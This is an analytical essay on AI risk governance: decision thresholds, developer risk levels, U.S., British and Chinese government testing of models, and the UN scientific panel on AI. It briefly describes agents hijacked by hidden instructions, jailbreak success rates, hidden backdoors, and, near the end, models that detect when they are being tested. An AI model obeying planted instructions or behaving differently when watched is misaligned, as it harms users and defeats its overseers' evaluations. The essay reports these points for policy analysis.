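This is "no significant difference" by the usual convention. The convention limits false alarms to about 5% when a model has no effect, but it doesn't limit the chance of missing a real effect, which depends on the size of the trial. Hong and colleagues had planned for a 90% chance of finding an effect, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group would finish. Far fewer did, and the researchers calculated afterward that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

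Nobody chose the 64% chance of missing a doubling, but anyone who treated the result as a clearance would be accepting it in order to keep false alarms at 5%. That trade-off suits someone who thinks a false alarm is much worse than missing a doubling, which few people who worry about epidemics believe.

Other results from the trial suggest that the models may have helped. The LLM group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis designed after the fact, the team pooled all five tasks and estimated that a typical task was 1.42 times as likely to succeed with a model's help. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability that the models helped at all was 85.5%. Someone who worries more about missing a danger will call this possible uplift, while someone who worries more about false alarms will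 say that the interval includes the possibility of no effect and that researchers who look again after a disappointing result often find something.

Someone has to decide how much help counts as dangerous before applying the decision rule, and no experiment can settle that. If any help at all counts, p is 85.5% and almost everyone should restrict the model. If help counts only when it more than doubles success, p is the chance that the true ratio is above 2, which is about 13% if the pooled estimate is treated as roughly lognormal. An official who thinks a missed danger is 10 times as bad as a false alarm would then restrict the model, while one who thinks it is 5 times as bad would release it, because her threshold is about 17%.

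These numbers only illustrate the rule, since the participants never had to set up a laboratory, acquire materials or carry out the whole procedure. Hong and colleagues also warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, because models and their users are improving.

The researchers also made a judgment of the kind Douglas describes. After the sessions ended, they lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure because of constraints in the experiment. They did this before anyone knew which participants had used the models, so they could not have been favoring either group. They disclosed the change, along with the low statistical power and the after-the-fact analysis. The trial involved several value judgments, but it does not support the charge that researchers hide them.

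### How developers set their thresholds

AI companies now set their own risk thresholds, and the wording of each threshold shifts the burden of proof. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. According to Reuters in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), the company paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls.

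Under this standard, a company treats the danger as real until evidence excludes it. This sets a very low threshold for p, which makes sense here because pausing some internal work does much less harm than missing a danger. But no test can bring p to zero, so OpenAI still had to judge how small a probability would count as ruled out. Readers can't learn what that probability is from the phrase "cannot rule out".

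On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identified Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for hacking. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing it. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Crossing the company's highest threshold therefore led to limits on who could use which abilities, but didn't stop the release. Jeffrey thought findings should work this way, with one result informing several decisions. It also means the public can learn little from the word "critical" about what the company will do. To release the model, OpenAI also had to judge how likely the refusals were to fail and how much failure was tolerable.

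Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true, because a model can help greatly with known methods and little with inventing new ones. But treating novelty as the dividing line is a value judgment. Anthropic could argue that a new pathogen might evade existing vaccines and kill far more people. Someone who agreed with the company on every test result could still argue that an old pathogen is bad enough, and that a significant boost to a well-funded attacker should already trigger the strictest measures.

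Competition can change a threshold too. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In the decision rule, M is the extra harm from going ahead instead of holding back. If a rival is about to build an equally dangerous model, one company's restraint prevents less harm, so M falls and the threshold rises, even though the model is as dangerous as before. The policy assumes this reasoning, which is valid if the rival will go ahead, but every competitor has a reason to forecast that its rivals will.

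A company's ratio is unlikely to match the public's. The company loses revenue if it restricts a safe model, while most of the harm from a dangerous one falls on strangers. Suppose a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm for society, but the company expects to bear only a tenth of the harm from the missed danger and all of the loss from the false alarm. Its ratio is then 10, and its threshold is 9% instead of 1%. At p = 5%, it would release a model that society would want it to restrict, even if its scientists had measured everything correctly. A company can also be too cautious, because if it worries about its reputation, it may ignore benefits that go to users and don't show up in its accounts.

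### Who accepts the risk

The European Union has written rules for deciding whether an AI model's risks are acceptable, but it leaves developers to set the threshold. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety and security chapter requires a company that signs to identify systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, and to define its own criteria for accepting each one. The criteria must include measurable risk tiers and a safety margin. The company may go ahead with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable.

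The developer makes the initial decision and must justify it in documents submitted to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Officials there can challenge the reasoning. But the code contains no figure for how much risk Europeans should bear, so a company using a weight of 10 and one using a weight of 100 could both follow its procedure in good faith.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that engineers can't answer "How safe is safe enough?" until a society has decided how much risk it will accept in return for a benefit, and that no society has done this for AI. In the meantime, developers and AI safety organizations have set their own thresholds, which Khlaaf and Myers West regard as a way around democratic institutions. Their main concern is the military, where they believe talk of an arms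 race with China has become an excuse for accepting unreliable systems.

They contrast this with nuclear power. The engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped found the analysis of technological risk. He proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. He also held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and that experts deciding what risk is acceptable is a mark of an autocratic society.

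The argument identifies a real gap, but its nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks. Starr, a technologist, proposed the limit that Khlaaf and Myers West quote, so even he went beyond measuring risk. The limit also assumes that someone can estimate deaths per person per year. Engineers could attempt that for a reactor because they can study how often its parts fail. Nobody can yet do it for a model that might help one attacker in a million, which is partly why AI companies set thresholds for capabilities instead of deaths. A threshold set without democratic approval is also not necessarily too loose. A legislature that wanted growth might have allowed Astra's release with fewer restrictions than OpenAI imposed.

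Their point about authority holds despite these objections. A company's scientists may know p better than anyone, but no one has ever asked most of the public how they would weigh M against F.

### Publishing the weights

Even if a society has not agreed on its risk tolerance, whoever reports a test result can partly remedy this by publishing the finding together with the decision it implies under several stated weights. The table does this for two probabilities used above, the officials' 5% and the rough 13% for a doubling of success in the laboratory trial.

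| A missed danger is worse than a false alarm by | Restrict if p is above | Decision at p = 5% | Decision at p = 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 16.7% | Release | Release |
| 10 times | 9.1% | Release | Restrict |
| 20 times | 4.8% | Restrict | Restrict |
| 100 times | 1.0% | Restrict | Restrict |

The scientists who fill in the table don't have to endorse any row. This approach has support on both sides of the philosophical dispute. Betz recommends findings of the form "if we accept these error rates, then the following holds", because scientists can state a value as an assumption without adopting it. Rudner thought that objectivity requires scientists to be precise about which value judgments they made and which they might have made. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, proposes that advisers list social values as separate premises and draw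 up several policy packages for different goals.

The table would also show people what they are disagreeing about. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, they found that optimists and pessimists differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. In the rule, that is a disagreement about p, so stating the weights would not resolve it. Podcast guests are not regulators deciding on a release, but the result is a reason not to assume that every dispute over AI risk is about values. Koçak and colleagues also found that speakers were less open about the values behind M and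 F than about p. They left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, more than any other kind of premise, compared with about 5% of their forecasts.

Someone still has to choose which weights to print, and a company could stop at 10 if 20 would look bad. Publishing the break-even ratio prevents this, because readers can compare it with any weight they like. The ratio is 19 when p is 5% and about 7 when p is 13%. The report should also list the earlier choices that could have changed p, such as whom the researchers recruited and what they counted as success, and include any results they have for the alternatives. It can do this without revealing anything that would help an attacker.

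A developer could still bias its estimate of p to get the answer it wants from the table. The estimate should therefore include a range and, where possible, come from someone who does not profit from the release.

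## What governments test for when they test a model for safety

Government agencies don't sell AI models, so their estimates of danger may be free of a developer's bias, but a government's own interests can influence a test at any step from defining "safety" to publishing a score. A government first names a property it wants models to have. An agency then writes test items and a rule for scoring each answer, and sets a pass mark or picks other models for comparison. Finally, the government publishes the result or uses it to decide who may offer a model to the public.

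The scoring rule usually shows whether a test item depends on politics. For example, an evaluator might give an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer) an email containing a hidden instruction to forward a password. The scorer only has to check whether the agent sent the password. If the item is a question about the status of Taiwan, the scorer needs an answer key, and officials in Washington and Beijing would write different ones.

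### Washington drops the word "safety"

The American institute began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security."

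Five days before the word "safety" was dropped from the agency's name, Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) that officials planned to keep it, and that an early draft of the press release gave the agency largely the same responsibilities as before.

The U.S. Department of Commerce told the renamed center to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." The center could run the same test of whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen under either name. But the department also told it to compare American systems with those of "adversaries," track the adoption of foreign AI, and look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' models. The center was also to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure "US dominance of international AI standards."

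In an opinion article, Carvao (2025) called the renaming a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. The center's list of duties is consistent with his point about competitiveness, but less clearly with his point about risk, because the list still included the most dangerous capabilities. It also included questions that only a foreign model can fail.

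In July 2025, the White House openly called for testing AI models for a political property. Its AI Action Plan called on the Commerce Department to evaluate Chinese models "for alignment with CCP [Chinese Communist Party] talking points and censorship", as the newsletter Lingua Sinica reported.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its first large comparison on September 30, 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

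In security tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login credentials. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

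Any government could accept the hijacking items, since a Chinese bank, like any other, doesn't want its software sending passwords to strangers. The jailbreak items require agreement on which requests are malicious. It is easy to agree about a request to write malware, but harder to agree about a request to help organize a protest.

CAISI separately tested how often the models repeated CCP narratives it considered inaccurate or misleading. It asked them 190 questions and called the results preliminary, according to the security news site iHLS. It reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models did. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives the rates for DeepSeek's V3.1, which repeated the narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3%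 for the American models.

Some questions about political subjects have factual answers. A Just Security article in favor of restricting Chinese models criticizes them for denying that the Tiananmen Square massacre happened and for presenting Beijing's territorial claims as settled. The massacre did happen, so an evaluator who marks a denial as false is following the evidence, even if the Chinese government would reject the question. Government acceptance of a question is therefore a poor test of whether its answer key is right.

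Testing every model for only one government's narratives was the more partisan choice. CAISI asked the American models the same questions, which makes the comparison fairer, but a model that repeated misleading claims from the U.S. government would not have scored worse for it. The center could fix this by testing every model for narratives from several governments, including its own.

Lutnick's claims went well beyond the measurements he was presenting. "This weakness isn't just technical," he said, adding that it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." The center had tested one Chinese company's models, so its results gave no reason to distrust a French or Canadian model. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the phrase "adversary AI", which also describes a model's origin rather than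 its performance.

Axios reported in *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) that Representative Darin LaHood hoped the findings would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The hijacking result is a decent argument for such a ban, because no agency should want an assistant that follows attackers' instructions. By the same argument, the government should also ban an equally vulnerable American model.

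### What the later American tests found

In December 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It included a "CCP alignment score", the average share of the Party's talking points that a model agreed with. Kimi agreed with about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic, so testing a model only in English may miss most of its political bias. These scores aren't comparable with DeepSeek's from September because CAISI had expanded the question set.

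Three evaluations in 2026 reported no score for political content: those of DeepSeek's V4 Pro in May, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 later that month. Two of them included results awkward for Washington. CAISI (2026) found V4 Pro cheaper to use than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, though stronger, automated attacks succeeded against it sooner than against the leading closed American models. An agency rigging its tests to discredit Chinese technology would be unlikely to publish these findings.

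The tests still involved a choice of benchmarks, and DeepSeek and CAISI chose different sets. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI put it about eight months behind. CAISI says it committed to its set in advance, and the set includes private tests that a developer can't train its model to pass. On a public science benchmark, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, they scored 44% and 60%.

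To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the scores, giving equal weight to five domains, including hacking and mathematics. Equal weighting is a value judgment, and it affects the overall result. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as an American model released six months before it, but in hacking it matched one released four months before. A minister worried about cyberattacks should use the four-month gap. Equal weighting doesn't favor either country, and anyone with the scores for each domain can choose different weights.

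CAISI also had to decide what to compare. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but tested the American models' safeguards with the companies' extra filters switched on, as the public gets them. It found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models. The comparison is reasonable if the worry is an attacker who downloads the model, since Z.ai can't filter the model's answers on someone else's computer. A business learns less from it about how Z.ai's own hosted service would behave, and CAISI warned that tests of that service might give different results.

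A government can also mislead by choosing which results to release. In June 2026, Hsiao wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, still appeared in July. By November, the center had changed its name again, to one that includes "super intelligence". It had no permanent leader and no longer published its research, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). If an agency publishes only the faults it finds in a rival's products, readers will get a distorted picture even if every number is correct.

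Congressional leaders have since proposed a rule that would make test scores largely irrelevant. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that on November 20, 2026, two Republican committee chairmen urged a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that these models' behavior can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect." That may be true, because a developer could hide a backdoor triggered only by a secret phrase. If so, no test result could clear a Chinese model. A ban on those grounds may be wise for a military network, but it rests on a judgment about whom to trust rather than on measured performance.

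### Anquan and the Chinese license

Chinese officials use one word, anquan, for both safety and security. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, explains that this blurs the line between extreme risks from AI and a wider range of concerns, from cybersecurity to politically sensitive content. China's early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required companies to carry out anquan evaluations, mainly of content. In a July 2024 policy document, by contrast, the Party's leaders called for oversight of AI anquan shortly after mentioning food, drugs and biosecurity, and dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. The word alone doesn't show which meaning is intended, so the test items matter more.

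China lists the risks it tests public chatbots for in a national standard released in March 2025 and in force since that November. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, has described the standard in detail. A company must file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and meet the regulator's standards before it can legally launch the model. The standard lists 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values," which include undermining national unity and endangering national security. Other risks are closer to international practice.

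In China, developers must write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every type of content and every language the service offers, and update it at least monthly. The country's cybersecurity standards committee set pass marks in February 2024 in TC260-003, a technical document that preceded the standard. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

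The limit on refusals matters because the questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. To pass, a developer has to get the model to give acceptable answers about politics rather than refuse to discuss it.

The China Media Project found an indication of what "acceptable" might mean in a set of sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standard. One of the bodies behind the standard helped write them. The questions treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratization as a way of undermining national unity. Academic research and public art can count as terrorism and extremism. The questions are not the standard itself, so the regulator's own reading of the standard may be narrower.

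Using English prompts, the group then asked three chatbots approved for use in China to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programs. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and GLM-4.5, from Zhipu (now Z.ai), named no programs and said that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programs, along with government-sponsored ones. When asked about Taiwan's democratization, Zhipu's model replied that there was no such process.

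The group reported a few answers and didn't put the same questions to non-Chinese models, so this was a demonstration rather than a measurement. But the answers are what one would expect from developers who had to meet the standard. CAISI's larger tests also found political bias in Chinese models.

The China Media Project thinks the standard probably shows how China mainly understands "AI safety", since ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese pledge on AI safety in December 2024 had helped to write the standard. That goes further than the evidence, because an internet regulator's rules for public chatbots will be mostly about speech, whatever other officials think about weapons or loss of control. Sheehan found serious concern about those dangers among Chinese scientists and in some policy documents. The standard does show that a company can't get a chatbot approved in China just by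 showing that it is hard to hack and won't help build a bomb.

The Chinese and American political tests have different consequences for a bad score. A model that repeats CCP narratives gets a bad report from CAISI, while a model that contradicts them may never launch in China. The tests also conflict, so a developer can't simply aim to pass both. If a chatbot says that Taiwan has no democratization process, that answer may raise its score on the Chinese test and lower it on the American one. More data won't settle which score is right, because nobody disputes what the model said.

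### When a political question exposes a technical fault

Leaving politics out of a test can hide security problems. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on China, reported a study in which the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike found signs that DeepSeek's models were more likely to write flawed code when the request contained references that Beijing considers sensitive, particularly to repressed minority groups. Such security flaws are defects in any country, but a benchmark that left political references out of its prompts to avoid controversy would miss them.

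It is also unclear how far a model's political bias carries over to products that other companies build on it. In tests for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a different result. One of DeepSeek's models claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, but a model researchers had trained from it said the evidence showed they existed. How a developer adapts the original may explain the difference. A government that cares about narratives should test the product people will use, because the original model's score may not apply to it.

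### New names in Britain and for the international network

The British government dropped "safety" before Washington did, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. If he was right, the new name described priorities the institute already had. The change could be lost in Chinese translation, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

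The international network later dropped "safety" from its name too. At its launch in San Francisco in November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called its members "technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety". After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government, which took over as coordinator, said the change would help the science of evaluation keep pace with the technology. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* adds the aim of building trust so that people adopt AI with confidence. Neither explains why the network removed the word "safety".

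The forum's change of name allows a rare before-and-after comparison. It had the same ten members under both names: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member under either. The more neutral name therefore had no visible effect on membership, although it may have made staying easier for the United States, which had already dropped "safety" from the name of its own center. The comparison is a weak test of the technical label because the members had called themselves technical from the start.

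### Items that rival governments could share

The tests differ in how much a government has to accept before it can use the results.

| Test | What the scorer counts | What a government must accept first |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking (CAISI) | How often the agent obeys an attacker | Software should obey its user |
| Hacking ability (UK AISI and CAISI) | Attack steps completed | The simulation resembles a real attack |
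| Dual-use chemistry (DualChem) | Correct answers, and willingness to answer risky questions | A ranking of dangers and benefits |
| CCP narratives (CAISI) | Answers that repeat a listed narrative | An American list covering one government |
| Core socialist values (China) | Answers that violate those values | The Party's view of national unity and state power |

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) gives an example of a hacking test, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result overstates what the model could do against a well-guarded company. A Chinese regulator would have as much reason to want this information as a British one, because criminals can use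 Kimi K3 against Chinese companies too.

The chemistry test depends on a value judgment, but rival governments may share it. Scale AI, an American data company, built DualChem with the US center from 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, models usually answered questions even when they recognized them as potentially dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, which required someone to rank the risks and benefits. Chinese and American officials might well rank them similarly, since neither government wants amateurs making nerve gas.

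One reply to critics of government testing is that a test can be sound on the risks that rival governments both test for, even if it is partisan on others. DeepSeek's models would have been just as easy to hijack if CAISI had never asked them about Chinese politics. This reply works because CAISI scored hijacking and political answers separately. If an agency combined them into one safety grade, a reader couldn't tell whether a low grade meant leaked passwords or an unwelcome answer about Taiwan. A Chinese approval has this problem, because it shows that a model met the whole standard but not how it did on each kind of risk.

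Separate scores don't help a rival that distrusts the evaluator. Chinese engineers can rerun the public hacking benchmarks, but not CAISI's private hijacking test. CAISI has a good technical reason to keep that test private, since developers can train models on any test they have seen, which makes the scores meaningless. Scale keeps DualChem's questions private for the same reason. If an agency publishes its questions, rivals can check the result, but the test stops being useful sooner.

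## Who sits on a scientific panel and what it may say

A government that distrusts a rival's tests might still accept a report by scientists both governments helped appoint. The United Nations is trying this with its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members review existing research and report once a year.

Governments control a scientific panel in three ways. They set its scope, choose its members and decide what its reports may say. Suppose a city sets up a panel on drinking water. If the members are all chemists, they may miss something a doctor would notice. If the panel may describe but not recommend, it can write that lead harms children but not that the city should replace its pipes.

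### How governments wrote the remit

UN member states agreed in September 2024 to create the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss policy. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations over the details and compiled a paper of proposed elements in February 2025. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) already called for "evidence-based" assessments and "geographical balance". The first full draft, in March, kept "evidence-based", as quoted in the International Chamber of Commerce's comments (ICC, 2025).

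By June 4, the United Nations' draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* no longer included the term "evidence-based". The June 24 draft included it again. The General Assembly adopted the final text as resolution 79/325 on August 26, 2025.

| | Draft of June 4 | Draft of June 24 | Resolution of August 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of assessment | "Scientific" | "Evidence-based scientific" | "Evidence-based scientific" |
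| Geography | One of the criteria for choosing members | Also part of the panel's definition: "balanced geographic representation" | Adds attention to countries at different levels of technological development |
| Military AI | Says only that the 2024 agreement dealt with the non-military domain | The resolution does not touch military AI | The panel's own activities exclude it too |
| Annual report | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" | The same | The same |
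| Conflicts of interest | Encourages candidates to disclose them | Requires disclosure | Requires disclosure |
| Members per country | No limit | Two | Two, and two per affiliation |

The drafts don't attribute wording to particular governments. In a June 4 covering letter published by the United Nations (2025), the negotiators from Spain and Costa Rica said they had combined member states' edits with their own compromise proposals. Some of the phrases have a likely source. In March, the Group of 77 (2025), a bloc of developing countries speaking jointly with China, had asked for equitable geographical representation "at all levels" of the panel. The European Union told the Assembly in August that it had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. That is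 consistent with the EU wanting "evidence-based" restored, but it doesn't show that the EU asked for it.

The drafts are even less help in identifying who proposed the other two phrases. *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, from CADE, a civil society project that follows digital diplomacy, notes that the June 4 draft added "non-prescriptive". The May version had asked only for a "policy-relevant" report. The military exclusion grew in stages, and the July 17 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) extended it to the panel's own activities. Any state with a large military AI program could have wanted that clause, so we can't work out who proposed it from who benefits.

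*Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the British human rights organization GPD, warned in June that excluding military uses from the panel's remit could leave out many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. A program that finds flaws in an operating system works equally well for a criminal gang and for an army, but the panel may assess only the gang's use of it. A defender of the exclusion could argue that governments would never have let a UN panel examine their weapons, so the alternative was no panel. That is plausible, though nobody tested it by putting a wider remit to a vote.

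A strict reader could use the term "evidence-based" to exclude any danger that hasn't happened yet. The panel read it more broadly, and in its first report it used laboratory results and trends to warn of catastrophic outcomes that nobody has observed.

### Who chose the 40 members

Governments considered several ways of choosing the panel's members, which differed in how much power they gave governments. The Group of 77 and China wanted government representatives to form a plenary, member states to elect a bureau to lead the panel, and independent scientists to serve in working groups below the bureau. The group said the panel had to balance "political legitimacy and scientific credibility".

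The May draft proposed an appointment committee of 20, half nominated by member states and half named by the UN secretary-general, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The June 4 draft dropped the committee. Under the final rules, the secretary-general publishes criteria, takes applications and recommends 40 candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them.

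GPD called the June change a "clear regression" toward control by states. That is fair relative to the May draft, but the Group of 77's plan would have given states much more control. Under the final system, a government can lobby the secretary-general beforehand, but it then gets a single vote on the whole list.

ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), from civil society organizations, had also asked in April for safeguards against capture of the panel by companies and states, including continuous disclosure of members' interests. The resolution requires that disclosure but doesn't require anyone to publish the results, though it does require donations to the panel to be public.

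The 40 members come from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two each, the maximum allowed. American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models that the panel's report counts for 2025, but the two countries have four of the 40 seats. People who accept that every member is an excellent scientist could still disagree about this distribution. Someone who wants the panel to know the most about frontier models could call it lopsided, while someone who wants it to know how those models work in Kinyarwanda or in a rural clinic would call it a good start.

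### The vote and what it shows

The General Assembly usually approves such lists without a vote, but on February 12, 2026, the United States asked for one. The Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote.

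The American delegate cited sovereignty and called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote and repeated the group's demand for a fair part in shaping AI governance.

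China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", meaning help with the computing power, skills, data and institutions that a country needs to build, use and test AI. The March draft had listed identifying capacity gaps as one of the panel's tasks. The final resolution instead covers capacity-building in a separate paragraph, which says that the panel's work will inform such efforts, so China was asking for more than the text guaranteed.

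Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. It could not vote against one person alone, so it abstained on all 40. The United Kingdom asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. Publishing them would be useful because readers can't tell what a consensus means without knowing how the members reached it.

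One reading of the vote is that the non-prescriptive remit failed, because it did not keep the United States on board. The American delegate objected even though a panel that may not recommend a rule can hardly regulate anything. She seems to have worried about what the UN would do with the panel's findings, which the wording of the mandate can't settle. The timing supports this, because the United States let the Assembly adopt the resolution by consensus in August 2025, on a day when it demanded a vote on a different text. The term "non-prescriptive" was in the resolution both then and in February, so it doesn't explain why Washington let the first decision pass and opposed the second.

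The remit can also be read as a success, since China, Iran and the European Union all supported the panel. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs it, later said that leaving out policy advice makes the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript.

The second reading is partly right, but it overstates the phrase's importance. In mid-June, GPD reported that the Group of 77 and China could not support the draft then under discussion, which already promised a non-prescriptive report. The group wanted more help for developing countries. The next draft added geographic balance to the panel's definition and long passages on capacity-building. The group backed the final text but insisted that being flexible did not mean giving up its priorities. The bargain over seats and development help therefore probably mattered at least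 as much as the reporting rule.

The rule also let governments vote yes without committing themselves to a policy, since the panel has no power to recommend anything. The 117 votes are therefore good evidence that rival states will accept a shared scientific body, but much weaker evidence that they agree about AI.

### What the panel reported

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on July 1, less than five months after the vote. Ressa said that the members wrote it in about a month and a half. It covers seven domains:

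- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability

This list is much wider than that of the second *International AI Safety Report*, although Yoshua Bengio chairs one project and co-chairs the other. The same scientist can evidently lead a broad report or a narrow one, depending on what the project is for.

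The panel's first main finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Developers largely design their own safety tests, and some models can detect when they are being tested. The panel finds no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

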